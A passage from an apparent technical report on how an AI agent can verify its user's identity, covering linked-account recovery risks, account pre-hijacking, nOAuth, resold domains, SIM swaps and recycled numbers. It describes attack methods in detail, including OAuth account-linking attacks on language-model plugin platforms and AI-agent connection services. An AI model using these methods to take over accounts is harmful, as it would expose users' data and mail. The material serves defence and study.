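The agent often has a third option, a step-up check such as asking Alice to confirm from her laptop. Assume that the check always gives the right answer, and that its delay and annoyance reduce the value of the outcome by *c*. Its expected value is then *pB* − *c*. Checking is better than refusing when *p* exceeds *c*/*B*, and better than acting at once when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. As before, there is a zone for human review between two thresholds, but the thresholds now depend on *B*, *L* and *c* instead of error rates.

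With *c* at 0.1, the agent should check before moving the meeting whenever *p* is between 0.1 and 0.995. At 0.983, the expected value is about 0.65 for acting at once and about 0.88 for checking first. The threshold of 0.952 therefore applies only if the agent must choose between obeying and refusing. If it can also check easily and reliably, the threshold for acting without checking rises, in this case to 0.995. Real checks are less reliable than this, and one that interrupts Alice many times a day has a higher *c* each time, because she may start approving requests without reading them.

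### What each extra identifier costs

Alice may want the agent to accept her on as many accounts as possible. Suppose it accepts five identifiers, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each one in a given year, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough to instruct the agent, the chance that an attacker gets in is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

If the agent requires two, an attacker needs at least two of the five:

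1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ = 0.098%.

The second rule cuts the risk by a factor of 50, but linking more identifiers raises the risk under both rules. The risk would have been 1% if the agent had accepted only one identifier, and 0.01% if it had accepted only two and required both. Five identifiers form ten pairs, and an attacker could get in with any of these pairs.

The extra identifiers do protect Alice against being locked out. If she has a 10% chance of being without each identifier when she needs it, again independently, she has none of the five only once in 100,000 times. She has fewer than two about 46 times in 100,000, so requiring two makes a lockout 46 times as likely, though still rare. Both sets of figures understate the risk if the identifiers fail together. For example, her phone number and her chat accounts may all be on one phone, which she could lose.

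### When one identifier can reset another

The risks also stop being independent when control of one account gives access to another. *User Account Access Graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to model all of a person's accounts, devices and credentials as points in a graph, with arrows showing what gives access to what. Arrows share a colour when access requires all of their starting points, such as a password and a code, and have different colours when any one is enough, such as a password or a recovery email.

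Suppose the agent demands two proofs from Alice, a code sent to her email and a code sent to her phone. Her email provider lets her log in with a password, or reset it with a text message. The graph then contains two rules:

- Agent: email **and** phone
- Email: password **or** phone

Substituting the second rule into the first gives "(password or phone) and phone", which reduces to "phone". Whoever controls the phone number can reset the email account and then supply both codes, so checking both identifiers proves no more than checking the phone alone.

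This removes most of the benefit of requiring two identifiers out of five. An attacker who takes the phone number now has two identifiers, so the chance of a break-in is the 1% risk to the phone number plus a small risk that he gets two of the other four directly. That adds up to 1.06%, nearly eleven times the earlier figure.

It also changes the odds for the payroll file. After the project name and the emailed code, the agent has odds of 59 and needs 10,000. Suppose it now texts a code to Alice's phone, which 95% of genuine senders and 0.5% of impostors can answer. The apparent ratio is 190, which would raise the odds to about 11,300, enough for the agent to release the file. But if the phone can reset the mailbox, everyone who controls the phone can also answer the emailed code. A quarter of the impostors who passed the email test (0.5% out of 2%) will then pass the phone test too. The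 true ratio is 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, and the odds reach only about 226. An agent that treated the two tests as independent would send the payroll file when the odds were less than a fortieth of what it needs.

Websites often have this weakness. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (Jin, Ji and colleagues, 2021) examined 201 online services and found that a texted code was enough to get into an account at all four of the big email providers checked. Someone who had only the texted codes could therefore get into a payment service that asked for both a texted and an emailed code. A person with the phone number and its codes could get into about 74% of the websites directly, and into others after collecting information from the first accounts. Only about 4% of the websites resisted both methods. Some of those services have since changed their procedures, but Wang and colleagues found the same flaw when they tested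 50 major websites between August and October 2024. Of the 33 that offered two-factor login, 12 (36.4%) could be entered with one factor, because they accepted the second factor to reset the first.

Email is the other common shortcut. Li, Chen and colleagues studied 239 busy websites in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* (2022) and found that access to the registered mailbox was enough to recover a password at 89.1% of them. They estimated that an attacker with only the mailbox could take over an account at a smaller share, 81.1%, because some sites also require a username or block unusual logins. Wang and colleagues got a similar result for accounts without two-factor login, where the mailbox alone was enough at 44 of 49 sites. If Alice's chat account is on such a site, an agent that accepts a chat message and an emailed code as two proofs may again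 have only one, because someone with access to her mailbox could provide both.

These studies show what websites allow, but Alice's risk depends on the settings she has chosen. The method in the 2019 paper automatically detected significant weaknesses in one user's accounts, which shows that it works but not how common the weaknesses are. For *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*, Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people and drew a graph for each. All but two used text messages as a second factor or for recovery on at least one account, and almost half let their phones display messages on the locked screen. Anyone who picked up such a phone could read a recovery code without unlocking it. In 14 of the graphs, the point that helped most to open other accounts was a device, and in eight of those it was the phone.

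Seven of the 20 participants had loops in their graphs. In three cases, two email accounts served as each other's recovery address, so access to either gave access to both. If Alice's work and family addresses were set up like this, the separation between her administrator and customer roles would fail even though the agent had recorded it correctly. The participants were aged 19 to 40 and many came from two university campuses, so the proportions may not hold for other people. None of the participants had a complete picture of how their own accounts were connected, and Alice probably could not describe her connections from memory either.

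Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security*, report a larger survey from January 2023 of 94 Google users and 91 Apple users. They scored each account by its weakest way in, and scored any way in that needs several proofs by the strongest of those proofs. Of the Google users, 76 had a recovery email and 64 a recovery phone, and these often lowered the account's score below that of the normal login. They could not inspect the recovery mailboxes, so they assumed the lowest score for all of them, which accounts for part of this result.

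They also point out that a service cannot tell whether a user's authenticator app is on the same phone that receives the text messages. Likewise, an agent that sees a correct code from each cannot tell whether one stolen phone produced both. The runtime needs to find out how Alice can recover each identifier and count those that share a recovery route as one proof. Her phone and email therefore count as one proof. Her laptop counts as a second if her company, which manages the laptop's certificate, won't reissue it based on a text message or an email.

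The answer can go out of date as users or attackers add and remove credentials. Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues extend account access graphs to cover these changes in *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*. For example, an attacker who had access to Alice's mailbox for an hour could add his own recovery number and still have a way in after she changed her password.

Alice could make her email and phone independent again by turning off recovery by text message, but she would then have one fewer way to get back into her email. Radomirović, in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (2025), observes that attackers have exploited some connections between accounts to steal cryptocurrency, while people have lost access to their own wallets because other connections were missing. In the survey by Büttner and Gruschka, losing the main phone could lock out 10 of the 94 Google users and 16 of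 the 91 Apple users. Hammann and colleagues interviewed someone who had moved abroad and given up an old phone number, and who could not get into either of two email accounts for 30 days.

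## Tests of account linking in federated login and device certificates

Recovery settings determine who can get back into an account. A service also has to decide which account a new login should open, and a mistake can let the wrong person into an account even if no one has stolen a password, phone or mailbox. Suppose Alice signed up for an online invoicing service last year with her work email address and a password, and today she clicks "Sign in with Google" instead. The service has to decide whether this Google user is the person who signed up last year, typically by comparing email addresses.

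### The published rules

After authenticating Alice, Google sends the invoicing service a signed message about her. The message follows OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, a protocol that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. It contains claims, such as her name and email address. Two of the claims are the issuer, which is the identity provider (here, Google), and the subject, which is Google's own label for Alice.

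Under the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, the issuer and subject together are the only identifier on which a service can rely. A provider must never reassign a subject to another user. But Alice may change her email address, and the provider may give her old one to a new employee. The standard therefore forbids services to use an email address, phone number, username or name as a unique identifier. A provider can mark an email address as verified, but this means only that it took steps to ensure that the user controlled the address at the time. In May 2025 the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, issued the same standard, including its clause on stable claims, as *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025).

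A subject is no use without its issuer. Providers assign subjects independently, so two of them could each have a user 1047, and NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* rule out processing a subject without accounting for the provider that issued it. NIST also published rules in July 2025 for linking several logins to one account:

- The user must be logged in to the account for any linking operation, and should log in with an identifier that is already linked before adding another.
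- Once a service removes an identifier from an account, it must refuse access through that identifier.
- The service must notify the user when it adds an identifier to an existing account, or removes one and keeps the account open.

The login requirement serves the same purpose as the handoff axiom, because something that already speaks for Alice has to authorize the new identifier. But only a logged-in session is required, so a service that met just the minimum would accept a new link from anyone using Alice's unlocked computer.

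A service sometimes holds a record of Alice before she first logs in, for instance because her company uploaded a staff list. NIST's *Glossary* calls matching such a record to an account "account resolution". The service may match on attributes, but they must single out one person, and the service must design the process so that no record is attached to the wrong person's login.

NIST also allows a service to grant different rights depending on which linked login the user signs in with. Alice's work and family logins could then lead to one account without giving the family login her administrator rights. A drawback of linking is that if Bob leaves his job and his employer closes his work login, he may still have access to his account at an outside service through a personal login he once linked to it.

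Identity providers can give each service a different subject identifier for the same user, to stop services from combining their records about her. This makes subject identifiers hard to match across services, even though they are the safe ones to rely on. Email addresses are easier to match, but relying on them is unsafe. An agent therefore can't safely link accounts from different services by comparing records, and the user has to link them by logging in to both.

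### Accounts that an attacker opens first

Sudhodanan and Paverd (2022), in *Pre-hijacked accounts*, tested what happens when an attacker signs up for a service in the victim's name before the victim does. He needs to know her email address and guess which services she will join. They describe five attacks, and for each they counted how many services were vulnerable among those that had the necessary features:

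- In a *classic-federated merge*, the attacker signs up with Alice's address and a password of his own. Alice later signs in through Google, and the service connects her login to the existing account because the addresses match. His password still works. (13 of 54 services)
- In an *unexpired session* attack, he signs up with her address and stays logged in. Alice learns that an account exists, assumes she has forgotten it and resets the password, but the reset doesn't log him out. (19 of 74)
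- In a *Trojan identifier* attack, he signs up with her address and then links his own Google login, phone number or second email address. The link survives her password reset. (12 of 49)
- In an *unexpired email change*, he asks the service to replace her address with his but delays confirming the request. Once she has recovered the account and started using it, he completes the change. (11 of 72)
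- In a *non-verifying provider* attack, he obtains a login in Alice's name from an identity provider that doesn't check email addresses. When Alice signs up with a password, the service merges the two. (1 of 3)

Sudhodanan and Paverd started from the 150 most popular websites in a traffic ranking and could test 75 of them. They tested by hand between January and June 2021, using their own accounts for both attacker and victim, and used fresh accounts to repeat any attack that seemed to work. They found 56 instances of the flaws, with at least one in 35 or more of the 75 services.

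Many services emailed the address to ask for confirmation, but the vast majority let the user start using the account before answering. Sudhodanan and Paverd assume that people ignore such messages from services they haven't joined. Some services checked only at sign-up, so an attacker could confirm his own address and then change the account's address to Alice's. Zoom required confirmation for free accounts but not for paid ones. When the victim arrived through federated login, Zoom's screen made it look as if she was creating a new account.

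The Trojan identifier attack shows that a stable identifier is not enough. The attacker's Google login has a proper issuer and subject, a pair nobody else will ever receive, and the service recognises him every time. The service went wrong when it let him attach that login to an account under an address he had never proved was his.

The counts describe these services in the first half of 2021. Some services have changed since, and their responses to the reports varied, so the figure of 35 can't serve as an estimate for today. Zoom rated the reports as high severity and fixed both of its flaws. LinkedIn began ending existing sessions by default after a password change. Instagram responded that its verification emails include a link for reporting a suspicious sign-up, and that users are responsible for spotting unfamiliar identifiers in their profiles. WordPress.com marked the reports "Not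 Applicable".

Sudhodanan and Paverd say that all five attacks would have been stopped if services had required users to verify their email address before using an account, provided that identity providers did the same. They also recommend that when a user resets a password, the service end all other sessions, cancel pending email changes and ask the user which linked identifiers to keep. Before merging two accounts, a service should require the user to prove control of both. Some of the services they tested avoided merging by letting several accounts share one address, which prevents different people's accounts from being merged but can leave one person's accounts unlinked.

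An agent runtime needs a similar clean-up of its linked accounts when Alice recovers her number after a SIM swap.

### Email addresses that an attacker can edit

On 20 June 2023 Omer Cohen of Descope, a login software company, disclosed a flaw he called nOAuth. It involved Microsoft's identity provider for organisations, now named Entra ID. Each organisation has its own directory, called a tenant, and its administrators can edit users' details. Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that the record of a user without a mailbox could contain any email address, possibly one that nobody had verified.

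Okta's *Saying "No Thanks" to nOAuth* (2023) describes the attack. The attacker sets up his own tenant, gives one of its users the victim's email address and signs in to an outside application with Microsoft's login. If the application finds accounts by email address, it opens the victim's account. Microsoft's message correctly gives the attacker's tenant as issuer and his user as subject, but the application ignores those claims when choosing the account. Multi-factor authentication on the victim's login doesn't prevent this, because the attacker signs in as his own user.

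Microsoft responded by leaving unverified email addresses out of the messages it sends to most, but not all, applications. Two years later, Woodruff, an identity architect at the security company Semperis, reported a retest in *nOAuth Abuse Alert*. Microsoft's gallery of outside applications that work with Entra ID included 1,017 that used OpenID Connect, and Woodruff's team tested the 104 that let anyone sign up without a salesperson. They created a victim account from one tenant, tried to enter it from another, and succeeded at nine applications (8.7%). One was a human resources system, which usually holds a lot of personal data.

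Microsoft's change applies by default to applications registered after June 2023. Older applications may still receive unverified addresses, and developers can turn the protection off. Developers have a legitimate need for the address, which they use to email their users, but the mistake is also using it to select an account. Many applications that passed the test emailed the user a link to prove control of the address before merging accounts.

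Woodruff suspects that applications offering only Microsoft's login are less likely to have such a check, because their developers don't expect two logins with the same address. Some vendors wrongly believed they had already fixed the flaw, and some vulnerable applications belonged to companies with security certifications.

Woodruff reported in a follow-up that the team tested 38 more applications in October and November 2025 and found two vulnerable, bringing the total to 11 out of 142, or 7.7%. One of the two had permission to read, change and send the user's Microsoft 365 email, so an intruder who entered the victim's account in that application could send email as the victim without breaking into the mailbox. An AI agent with access to Alice's email would expose her in the same way if it linked an intruder to her profile.

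Microsoft rated the flaw moderate, while Semperis rated it severe. Microsoft has told vendors that it may remove applications from its gallery if they don't fix the flaw. Customers can do little except press the vendor or stop using the application.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft nOAuth Flaw Still Exposes SaaS Apps Two Years After Discovery* (2025) estimated that at least 15,000 applications are vulnerable, by taking 10% of an estimated 150,000. This goes well beyond the evidence. Woodruff's team found nine vulnerable applications among 104 but chose ones that were easy to sign up for, and not every application uses Entra ID. Even if the sample had been random, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 16%. Woodruff's follow-up calls the total impossible to quantify, though he doubts that his team has found every vulnerable application.

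### Addresses that change hands

A verified email address can still lead to the wrong person. When a start-up closes and stops paying for its domain, anyone can buy the domain and recreate former employees' email addresses. Google can then correctly confirm that the buyer controls a former employee's address.

Truffle Security's *Millions at Risk Due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, published in January 2025, reports a test in which a buyer acquired a company's lapsed domain. The buyer could not read old email but could recreate former employees' addresses and use them with Google's login. This gave the buyer access to the former employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and human resources systems, some of which held social security numbers. A stranger who bought a lapsed domain could therefore read a former employee's conversations with an AI assistant.

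Google first replied that its login was working as intended. A spokesperson later advised companies to close out their domains properly and developers to identify users by their subject identifier, according to Candid.Technology's *Google OAuth flaw exposes millions to data breach risk*. A recreated account would have a new subject identifier, so an application that identified users this way would treat the domain's buyer as a new user.

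Truffle Security objects that the subject is less stable than the standard requires, changing in about 0.04% of logins through Google. Google disputes this, according to the login software company WorkOS. If Truffle Security is right, an application that relied on the subject alone would fail to recognise a returning user about once in 2,500 logins. At a large service this would happen many times a day, and the operators would be tempted to fall back on the email address, which would let the buyer of an old domain into accounts tied to its addresses. It would be safer to ask users for proof that doesn't depend on the domain, such as a code from an authenticator app they had set up earlier. Truffle Security proposed that Google add two permanent identifiers to its messages, one for the user and one for the organisation's workspace.

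Its estimate that more than 10 million accounts could be at risk comes from multiplication. It found over 100,000 defunct start-up domains for sale, so the estimate implies about 100 accounts per domain. The experiment involved one domain. It showed that the method worked at several well-known services, but it did not measure how many domains would yield accounts or how many buyers have tried it.

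### Links that join the wrong pair

An AI assistant may also need access to Alice's accounts elsewhere, such as her calendar or file storage. To connect Dropbox, for example, she clicks a button in the assistant and approves the request on Dropbox's site, which sends her browser back to the assistant with evidence of the approval. To record the link correctly, the assistant must keep track of which user made the request and which outside service the approval is for.

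Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, examined this kind of linking on integration platforms, such as workflow tools, virtual assistants and smart homes, which connect a user's accounts at many services. These platforms let outside developers publish apps in an open marketplace, so a user may connect a malicious app that could exploit the platform's handling of OAuth.

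*One Hack to Rule Them All* (Luo and Lecomte, 2024) presented preliminary results at a security conference and included language-model platforms with plugins. According to its abstract, the researchers could exploit account linking on 24 of 25 mainstream platforms, leading to account takeovers or leaks of private data. The vulnerable platforms had failed to check that an approval belonged to the intended user and to the service being connected.

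If a platform doesn't check that the same user began and approved a request, Alice's approval can complete an attacker's request and give his assistant access to her Dropbox files. If it doesn't track which service an approval is for, an approval meant for Dropbox can reach a malicious app. In both cases the platform makes the wrong link, even though Alice may have logged in correctly everywhere and every identifier may be stable.

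The count of 24 is from 2024, and Luo and colleagues have since worked with the affected vendors on fixes. The problem also occurs in newer products that use OAuth. *Back to the Future* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows how old web attacks reappear in services that manage OAuth connections for developers of AI agents. In some of these services, one user or tool can misuse access that belongs to another, which is a new form of the confused deputy. In December 2025, Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues published *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, a draft co-written by Luo that extends the official security advice to newly discovered threats.

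### Certificates and the accounts they open

The certificate on Alice's laptop seems safer than any of this because the laptop can prove cryptographically that it holds the matching private key, but that proof doesn't establish which account the certificate should open. On a Windows company network, a server called a domain controller receives the certificate and looks up the account in a separate step, which can go wrong even when the cryptography is sound.

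Administrators can record the connection between a certificate and an account in six ways. Microsoft's *KB5014754*, a support document on the subject, rates them as follows:

| What the certificate and the account record must share | Rating |
|---|---|
| Issuer and subject name | Weak |
| Subject name alone | Weak |
| Email address | Weak |
| Issuer and serial number | Strong, recommended |
| Identifier of the key | Strong |
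| Fingerprint of the public key | Strong |

In general, a mapping is strong if it uses an identifier that nobody can reuse. The issuer and subject in the top row don't meet this test, because a certificate's subject is a name that a later employee or computer may also have. OpenID Connect treats issuer and subject as the one safe combination because its subject is a label that the provider must never reassign.

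On 10 May 2022 Microsoft patched three related flaws, including CVE-2022-26923, that could let an attacker gain higher privileges through a certificate. Certificate logins had ignored the dollar sign at the end of a computer's name, and two kinds of Windows account name could conflict. Both problems let an attacker make a certificate appear to belong to a different account. Since the patch, Microsoft's certificate servers by default write the account's security identifier, a number Windows uses in place of the name, into each new certificate. The domain controller refuses the login if this number doesn't match the account. Certificates from other companies' servers don't get this protection automatically.

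Microsoft took more than three years to enforce the stricter rule. At first, domain controllers accepted most weak mappings and logged a warning. From April 2023, administrators could no longer switch the checks off entirely. Microsoft had planned full enforcement for later that year but postponed it to 11 February 2025, when domain controllers began to reject weakly mapped certificates by default. Administrators could return to the lenient setting until the update of 9 September 2025 removed that option. One exception allows mapping by name if the certificate issuer attests to certain security guarantees, a practice common in government. Microsoft advises against using this exception without a strong need and deep knowledge of the system.

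Strict matching can cause false splits here too. If the company maps Alice's laptop by certificate serial number and then renews the certificate, the new one has a different number and the laptop is locked out until somebody updates the record. The security identifier avoids this because it belongs to the account and stays the same when the certificate changes.

During the lenient period, domain controllers also refused a weakly mapped certificate that was older than the account it pointed to. The certificate must have been issued for something else, since the account didn't exist yet. Services could use the same reasoning against pre-hijacking. When Alice first proves that she controls her address, anything already attached to the account is suspect, including open sessions, linked logins and pending changes.

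### Choosing a joining key

In most of these cases, a service joined two records by an attribute that somebody could change, that could pass to a new holder, or that nobody had verified. ServiceNow's AI agent software had the same fault when it linked an outside sender to an employee's account by email address. A service could email the address before creating or merging an account, look up accounts only by issuer and subject, or require a login to the existing account before adding another login, but these defences are not interchangeable.

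| Attack | Email the address first | Find accounts by issuer and subject | Log in to the existing account first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic-federated merge | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Trojan identifier | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| nOAuth | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Resold domain | No effect | Stops it | Fails if email can reset the password |

Sending a confirmation email does not stop someone who has bought the address's domain, because he receives the message. Matching accounts on issuer and subject does not stop a Trojan identifier, since the attacker linked his own genuine login. Together, the two checks cover every row of the table. They would not stop the attacks on integration platforms. To prevent those, the platform must tie each approval to the user and service it was for.

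For Alice's agent, this means storing the issuer and subject of her work login, and the service name and user ID of a chat account. The agent can keep her email address for sending her messages.

### From a flaw to an attack

Sudhodanan and Paverd broke only into accounts they had set up themselves, as did Woodruff's team. Truffle Security opened accounts that had belonged to a real company's employees, but did so to demonstrate the flaw. These tests show that a flaw can be exploited, but not how many people have lost accounts to criminals. An attack also requires someone who wants a particular account, and pre-hijacking requires a victim who later joins the service. Criminals might exploit a flaw in an obscure payroll service more often than one on a popular site.

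The success rates also don't show that one flaw is more common than another, or that services have improved. The rate was 47% for popular websites in 2021, 96% for integration platforms in 2024 and 7.7% for applications in Microsoft's gallery by late 2025. Sudhodanan and Paverd counted a website as vulnerable if any of five attacks worked, while Woodruff tried only one attack. Sudhodanan and Paverd also expect popular websites to have better security than most, so their figure would underestimate the rate for the web as a whole. Woodruff tested applications with free sign-up, which may be more or less secure than those sold through a sales team, and the tests can't show which.

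Victims often don't have the records needed to count actual attacks. In nOAuth, the attacker signs in through his own tenant, so the login never appears in the logs of the victim's company. Woodruff suggests looking for logins that the application recorded and the company's Entra ID did not. Many applications don't supply the necessary logs, and Entra ID's sign-in logs don't record the subject, which makes the two sets of logs hard to match. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using the flaw.

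Criminals have used closely related methods. Krebs on Security's *Crooks Bypassed Google's Email Verification to Create Workspace Accounts, Access 3rd-Party Services* (2024) describes how attackers got accounts under email addresses they had not proved they owned, then used those accounts to log in to other services. A person who described themselves as a victim disputed Google's version of events and said the attacks had begun in early June. On 12 July 2024, attackers hijacked several domains belonging to cryptocurrency businesses that were customers of the web-hosting company Squarespace but had not yet set up their accounts there. Squarespace blamed a weakness in its OAuth logins and said it fixed the problem within hours.

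## Measurements of SIM swapping and recycled phone numbers

A phone number can change hands, much as a lapsed email domain can. Suppose Alice's agent texts a code to her number and gets it back a minute later. Whoever returned the code could read messages to that number during that minute, or got the code from someone who could. The agent can't tell from this whether the number is still Alice's or who will hold it next month.

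### Three ways to lose a number

Carriers record which SIM card goes with each phone number and send calls and texts to that card. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways of changing this record. In a SIM swap, the number stays with the same carrier but moves to another card, which takes two hours at most and is often instantaneous. In a port-out, the number moves to an account at another carrier, which can take several days. Both are ordinary services for people who replace a phone or change carriers, but they become attacks when the carrier accepts the request from someone who isn't the customer. The customer's phone then loses service, and the thief receives the customer's texts.

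The third way needs no deception. If Alice gives up her number or stops paying for it, the carrier will eventually assign it to somebody else, who then has every right to it and can answer any code sent to it. Unlike in a swap, the carrier is right about who its customer is. The agent's own table is out of date, so better checks at the carrier would not help.

### Fifty staged swaps

Lee and colleagues at Princeton University tested how five US carriers handled SIM swap requests. They opened ten prepaid accounts with each carrier and built up at least a week of calls and texts on each account. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service, said their SIM was faulty and asked to move the number to a new card. They played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number. When they couldn't answer a question, they claimed to have forgotten or gave a wrong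 answer.

They got the number in 39 of the 50 calls:

| Carrier | Successes in 10 calls | What the carrier accepted as proof |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8 calls), recently dialled numbers (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recently dialled numbers (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Nothing |
| US Mobile | 3 | Nothing |

Four of the carriers supported a PIN or password and always asked for it first. After the callers failed that question, the representative asked another, and one correct answer was enough regardless of earlier failures. In record linkage terms, the carriers gave a failed test no weight, so an impostor only had to answer the easiest question correctly.

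The seemingly private details that worked at the three large carriers came from two records that an outsider could influence before calling. He could then correctly report an entry that he had caused himself. Lee and colleagues considered this worse than the familiar problem of stolen personal details, because the attacker didn't have to steal anything.

They judged most of the other questions weak too. Addresses and birth dates are often public, malicious phone apps can read serial numbers, and people choose guessable answers to security questions. Tracfone and US Mobile relied largely on such details, which the simulated attacker didn't have, although a real attacker might well have looked them up. In all nine successful attempts at these two carriers, the representative changed the SIM without getting a correct answer, so the carriers' software can't have required one. Some representatives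 gave away parts of a billing or email address as hints. One at AT&T let the caller guess a date and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer.

The callers used no persuasion beyond their script, so a skilled impostor would probably have done at least as well. But ten calls per carrier is a small sample, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. Prepaid plans made up only 21% of US wireless connections at the time. Lee and colleagues also tried one contract account at each of the three large carriers and saw signs of stricter checks, but they present this as anecdotal. T-Mobile told them in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. The results are seven years old and don't show how any of these carriers would respond today.

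### What a stolen number opened

The same study examined 145 websites that offered login codes by text or phone call. At 83 of them, the recommended or compulsory settings would let in anyone who had the password and the phone number. At 17, the number alone was enough under some settings, because a text could also reset the password. Thirteen of the 17 recommended those settings or applied them by default.

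Princeton University hosts the full list, which includes Amazon, Microsoft, PayPal, Venmo and Yahoo. The researchers notified all 17 companies in January 2020. *Vulnerability reporting is dysfunctional* (2020) reports that nine of the sites were still vulnerable by default sixty days later. Five companies never replied. PayPal replied that the problem was the carriers' to fix. The carriers did hand out numbers too easily, but PayPal had chosen to let anyone who controlled a number into the account.

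Someone later exploited a similar weakness at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. On 9 January 2024, a post on the SEC's X account announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin, which it did not do until the next day. About fifteen minutes after the post, the SEC's chair wrote from his own account that someone had compromised the agency's account. According to the US Department of Justice, the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction.

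The SEC said in a statement on 22 January that an attacker had taken control of the phone number attached to its X account and used it to reset the password. The attacker got the number through the carrier, and the SEC found no sign that he had entered its own systems. The account had no second factor at the time because X had switched it off in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble logging in. Staff turned it back on only after the attack.

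According to the Justice Department, Eric Council Jr. took a false identity card to a phone shop, obtained a replacement SIM for the number and passed the reset codes to his accomplices. He pleaded guilty in February 2025, and a court sentenced him to 14 months in prison that May. Lee and colleagues had suggested that carriers let customers block changes requested by phone and require a shop visit instead, but Council's attack succeeded in a shop.

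X, then called Twitter, was not among the 17 websites. According to the Princeton list, in 2020 it let users reset a password by text message only if the account had no second factor. If that was still its policy in 2024, the SEC's staff made such a reset possible when they asked X to remove the second factor, which was locking them out. Removing it fixed a false split, since X had been rejecting the account's real users, but would also have allowed a false merge with anyone who took over the phone number.

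### Numbers with a new holder

US carriers disconnect about 35 million phone numbers a year and reassign most of them. In *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers* (2021), Lee and Narayanan examined 259 numbers that T-Mobile and Verizon were offering to customers in 2020. They looked up each number on two people-search services, which sell personal information, and checked whether it was linked to an account at Amazon, AOL, Facebook, Google, PayPal or Yahoo.

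At least 215 of the numbers (83%) had belonged to someone before. The search services had information about an owner for 171 (66%). Another count also came to 171, though not all the same ones: numbers attached to an existing account on at least one of the six websites. One hundred were attached to an account at Amazon, AOL, PayPal or Yahoo, where a phone number alone could be enough to get into the account.

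Lee and Narayanan stopped each check as soon as they knew that an account existed, to avoid harming its owner, so they don't know how many of the 171 numbers a new customer could have used to get into an old account. They were confident about 68 numbers (26% of the sample), because those were attached to Yahoo or AOL accounts and neither company offered a safer setting. They had also picked numbers that looked recycled, as an attacker would, so the share of all available numbers with an old account attached would be lower. They estimated that a Verizon prepaid customer who changed numbers online without selecting for recycled ones would get one about 42% of the time.

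US rules require a carrier to leave a disconnected number unused for at least 45 days. The carrier can wait up to 90 days, or 365 if the number belonged to a business. Few customers could have known this in 2020. Lee and Narayanan phoned T-Mobile and Verizon 13 times each to ask about the waiting period and got seven different answers from T-Mobile and eight from Verizon, ranging from one hour to a year. Both companies have since added the 45-day minimum to their support pages. Numbers didn't stay available for long. More than 86% of the numbers on offer in a sample of Verizon's blocks in September were gone by the end of October.

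Lee and Narayanan obtained 200 recycled numbers and monitored each for a week to see what a new holder receives without trying. Nineteen (9.5%) got sensitive calls or texts meant for the previous owner. Six of these got login codes, and 14 got personal calls or texts, such as calls from pharmacies and hospitals. The researchers recorded only who called or texted and never read the messages, so they will have missed some sensitive ones. But they also chose numbers that still had an online account attached, so 9.5% is a poor estimate for recycled numbers in general.

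Someone who gives up a phone number can prevent its reassignment by "parking" it, which means transferring it to a cheap service that holds it. Lee and Narayanan recommend this in particular to people who change their number to escape an abusive partner, because the partner could otherwise wait for the old number to become available and take it.

### How often it happens

Neither study measured how many people lose their numbers to criminals. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counts reports from the public, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives three years of figures for SIM swaps:

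| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million |

Reported losses from SIM swapping fell by almost two-thirds while complaints fell by a tenth. These figures don't show that SIM swapping is rare or becoming less harmful. The FBI assigns each complaint to a single type of crime, so a swap that emptied somebody's investment account may appear under another heading. The centre also received about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, but didn't report how many began with a stolen phone number. The figures depend entirely on what people submit, and an unknown number of victims never report (CyberScoop, 2026).

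In Britain, by contrast, recorded SIM swaps are rising. Cifas, a fraud prevention service, collects cases from its member organisations. In *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, an article for the consumer group Which?, Cavaglieri (2026) reports that SIM swaps in the Cifas database grew by 38% in 2025, and blames weak security checks at the networks. In the first half of 2026 they rose by 402% on the same months of 2025, as Cifas reported in *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026).

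Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) counts 4,109 SIM swaps in six months, which implies about 820 a year earlier. It also says SIM swaps now make up 10% of all filings. This probably means 10% of account takeovers, since Cifas recorded nearly 40,000 of those in the same six months. The figure can't refer to the whole database, which took in more than 444,000 cases in 2025 according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026).

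Britain recorded four times as many SIM swaps in half a year as the FBI did in a full year, though it has about a fifth of the US population. SIM swapping may be more common in Britain, but much of the gap probably comes from who reports it. Companies file cases with Cifas, while American victims have to recognise what happened to them and find the FBI's website. Changes in how Cifas members file cases could also account for some of the British increase.

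To estimate how likely an impostor is to answer a code sent to Alice's phone, an agent's designer would also need to know what share of her potential impostors would attempt a SIM swap. The staged calls and complaint counts don't measure that share, which surely depends on what Alice's agent can do for an impostor.

### Rules for carriers and for texted codes

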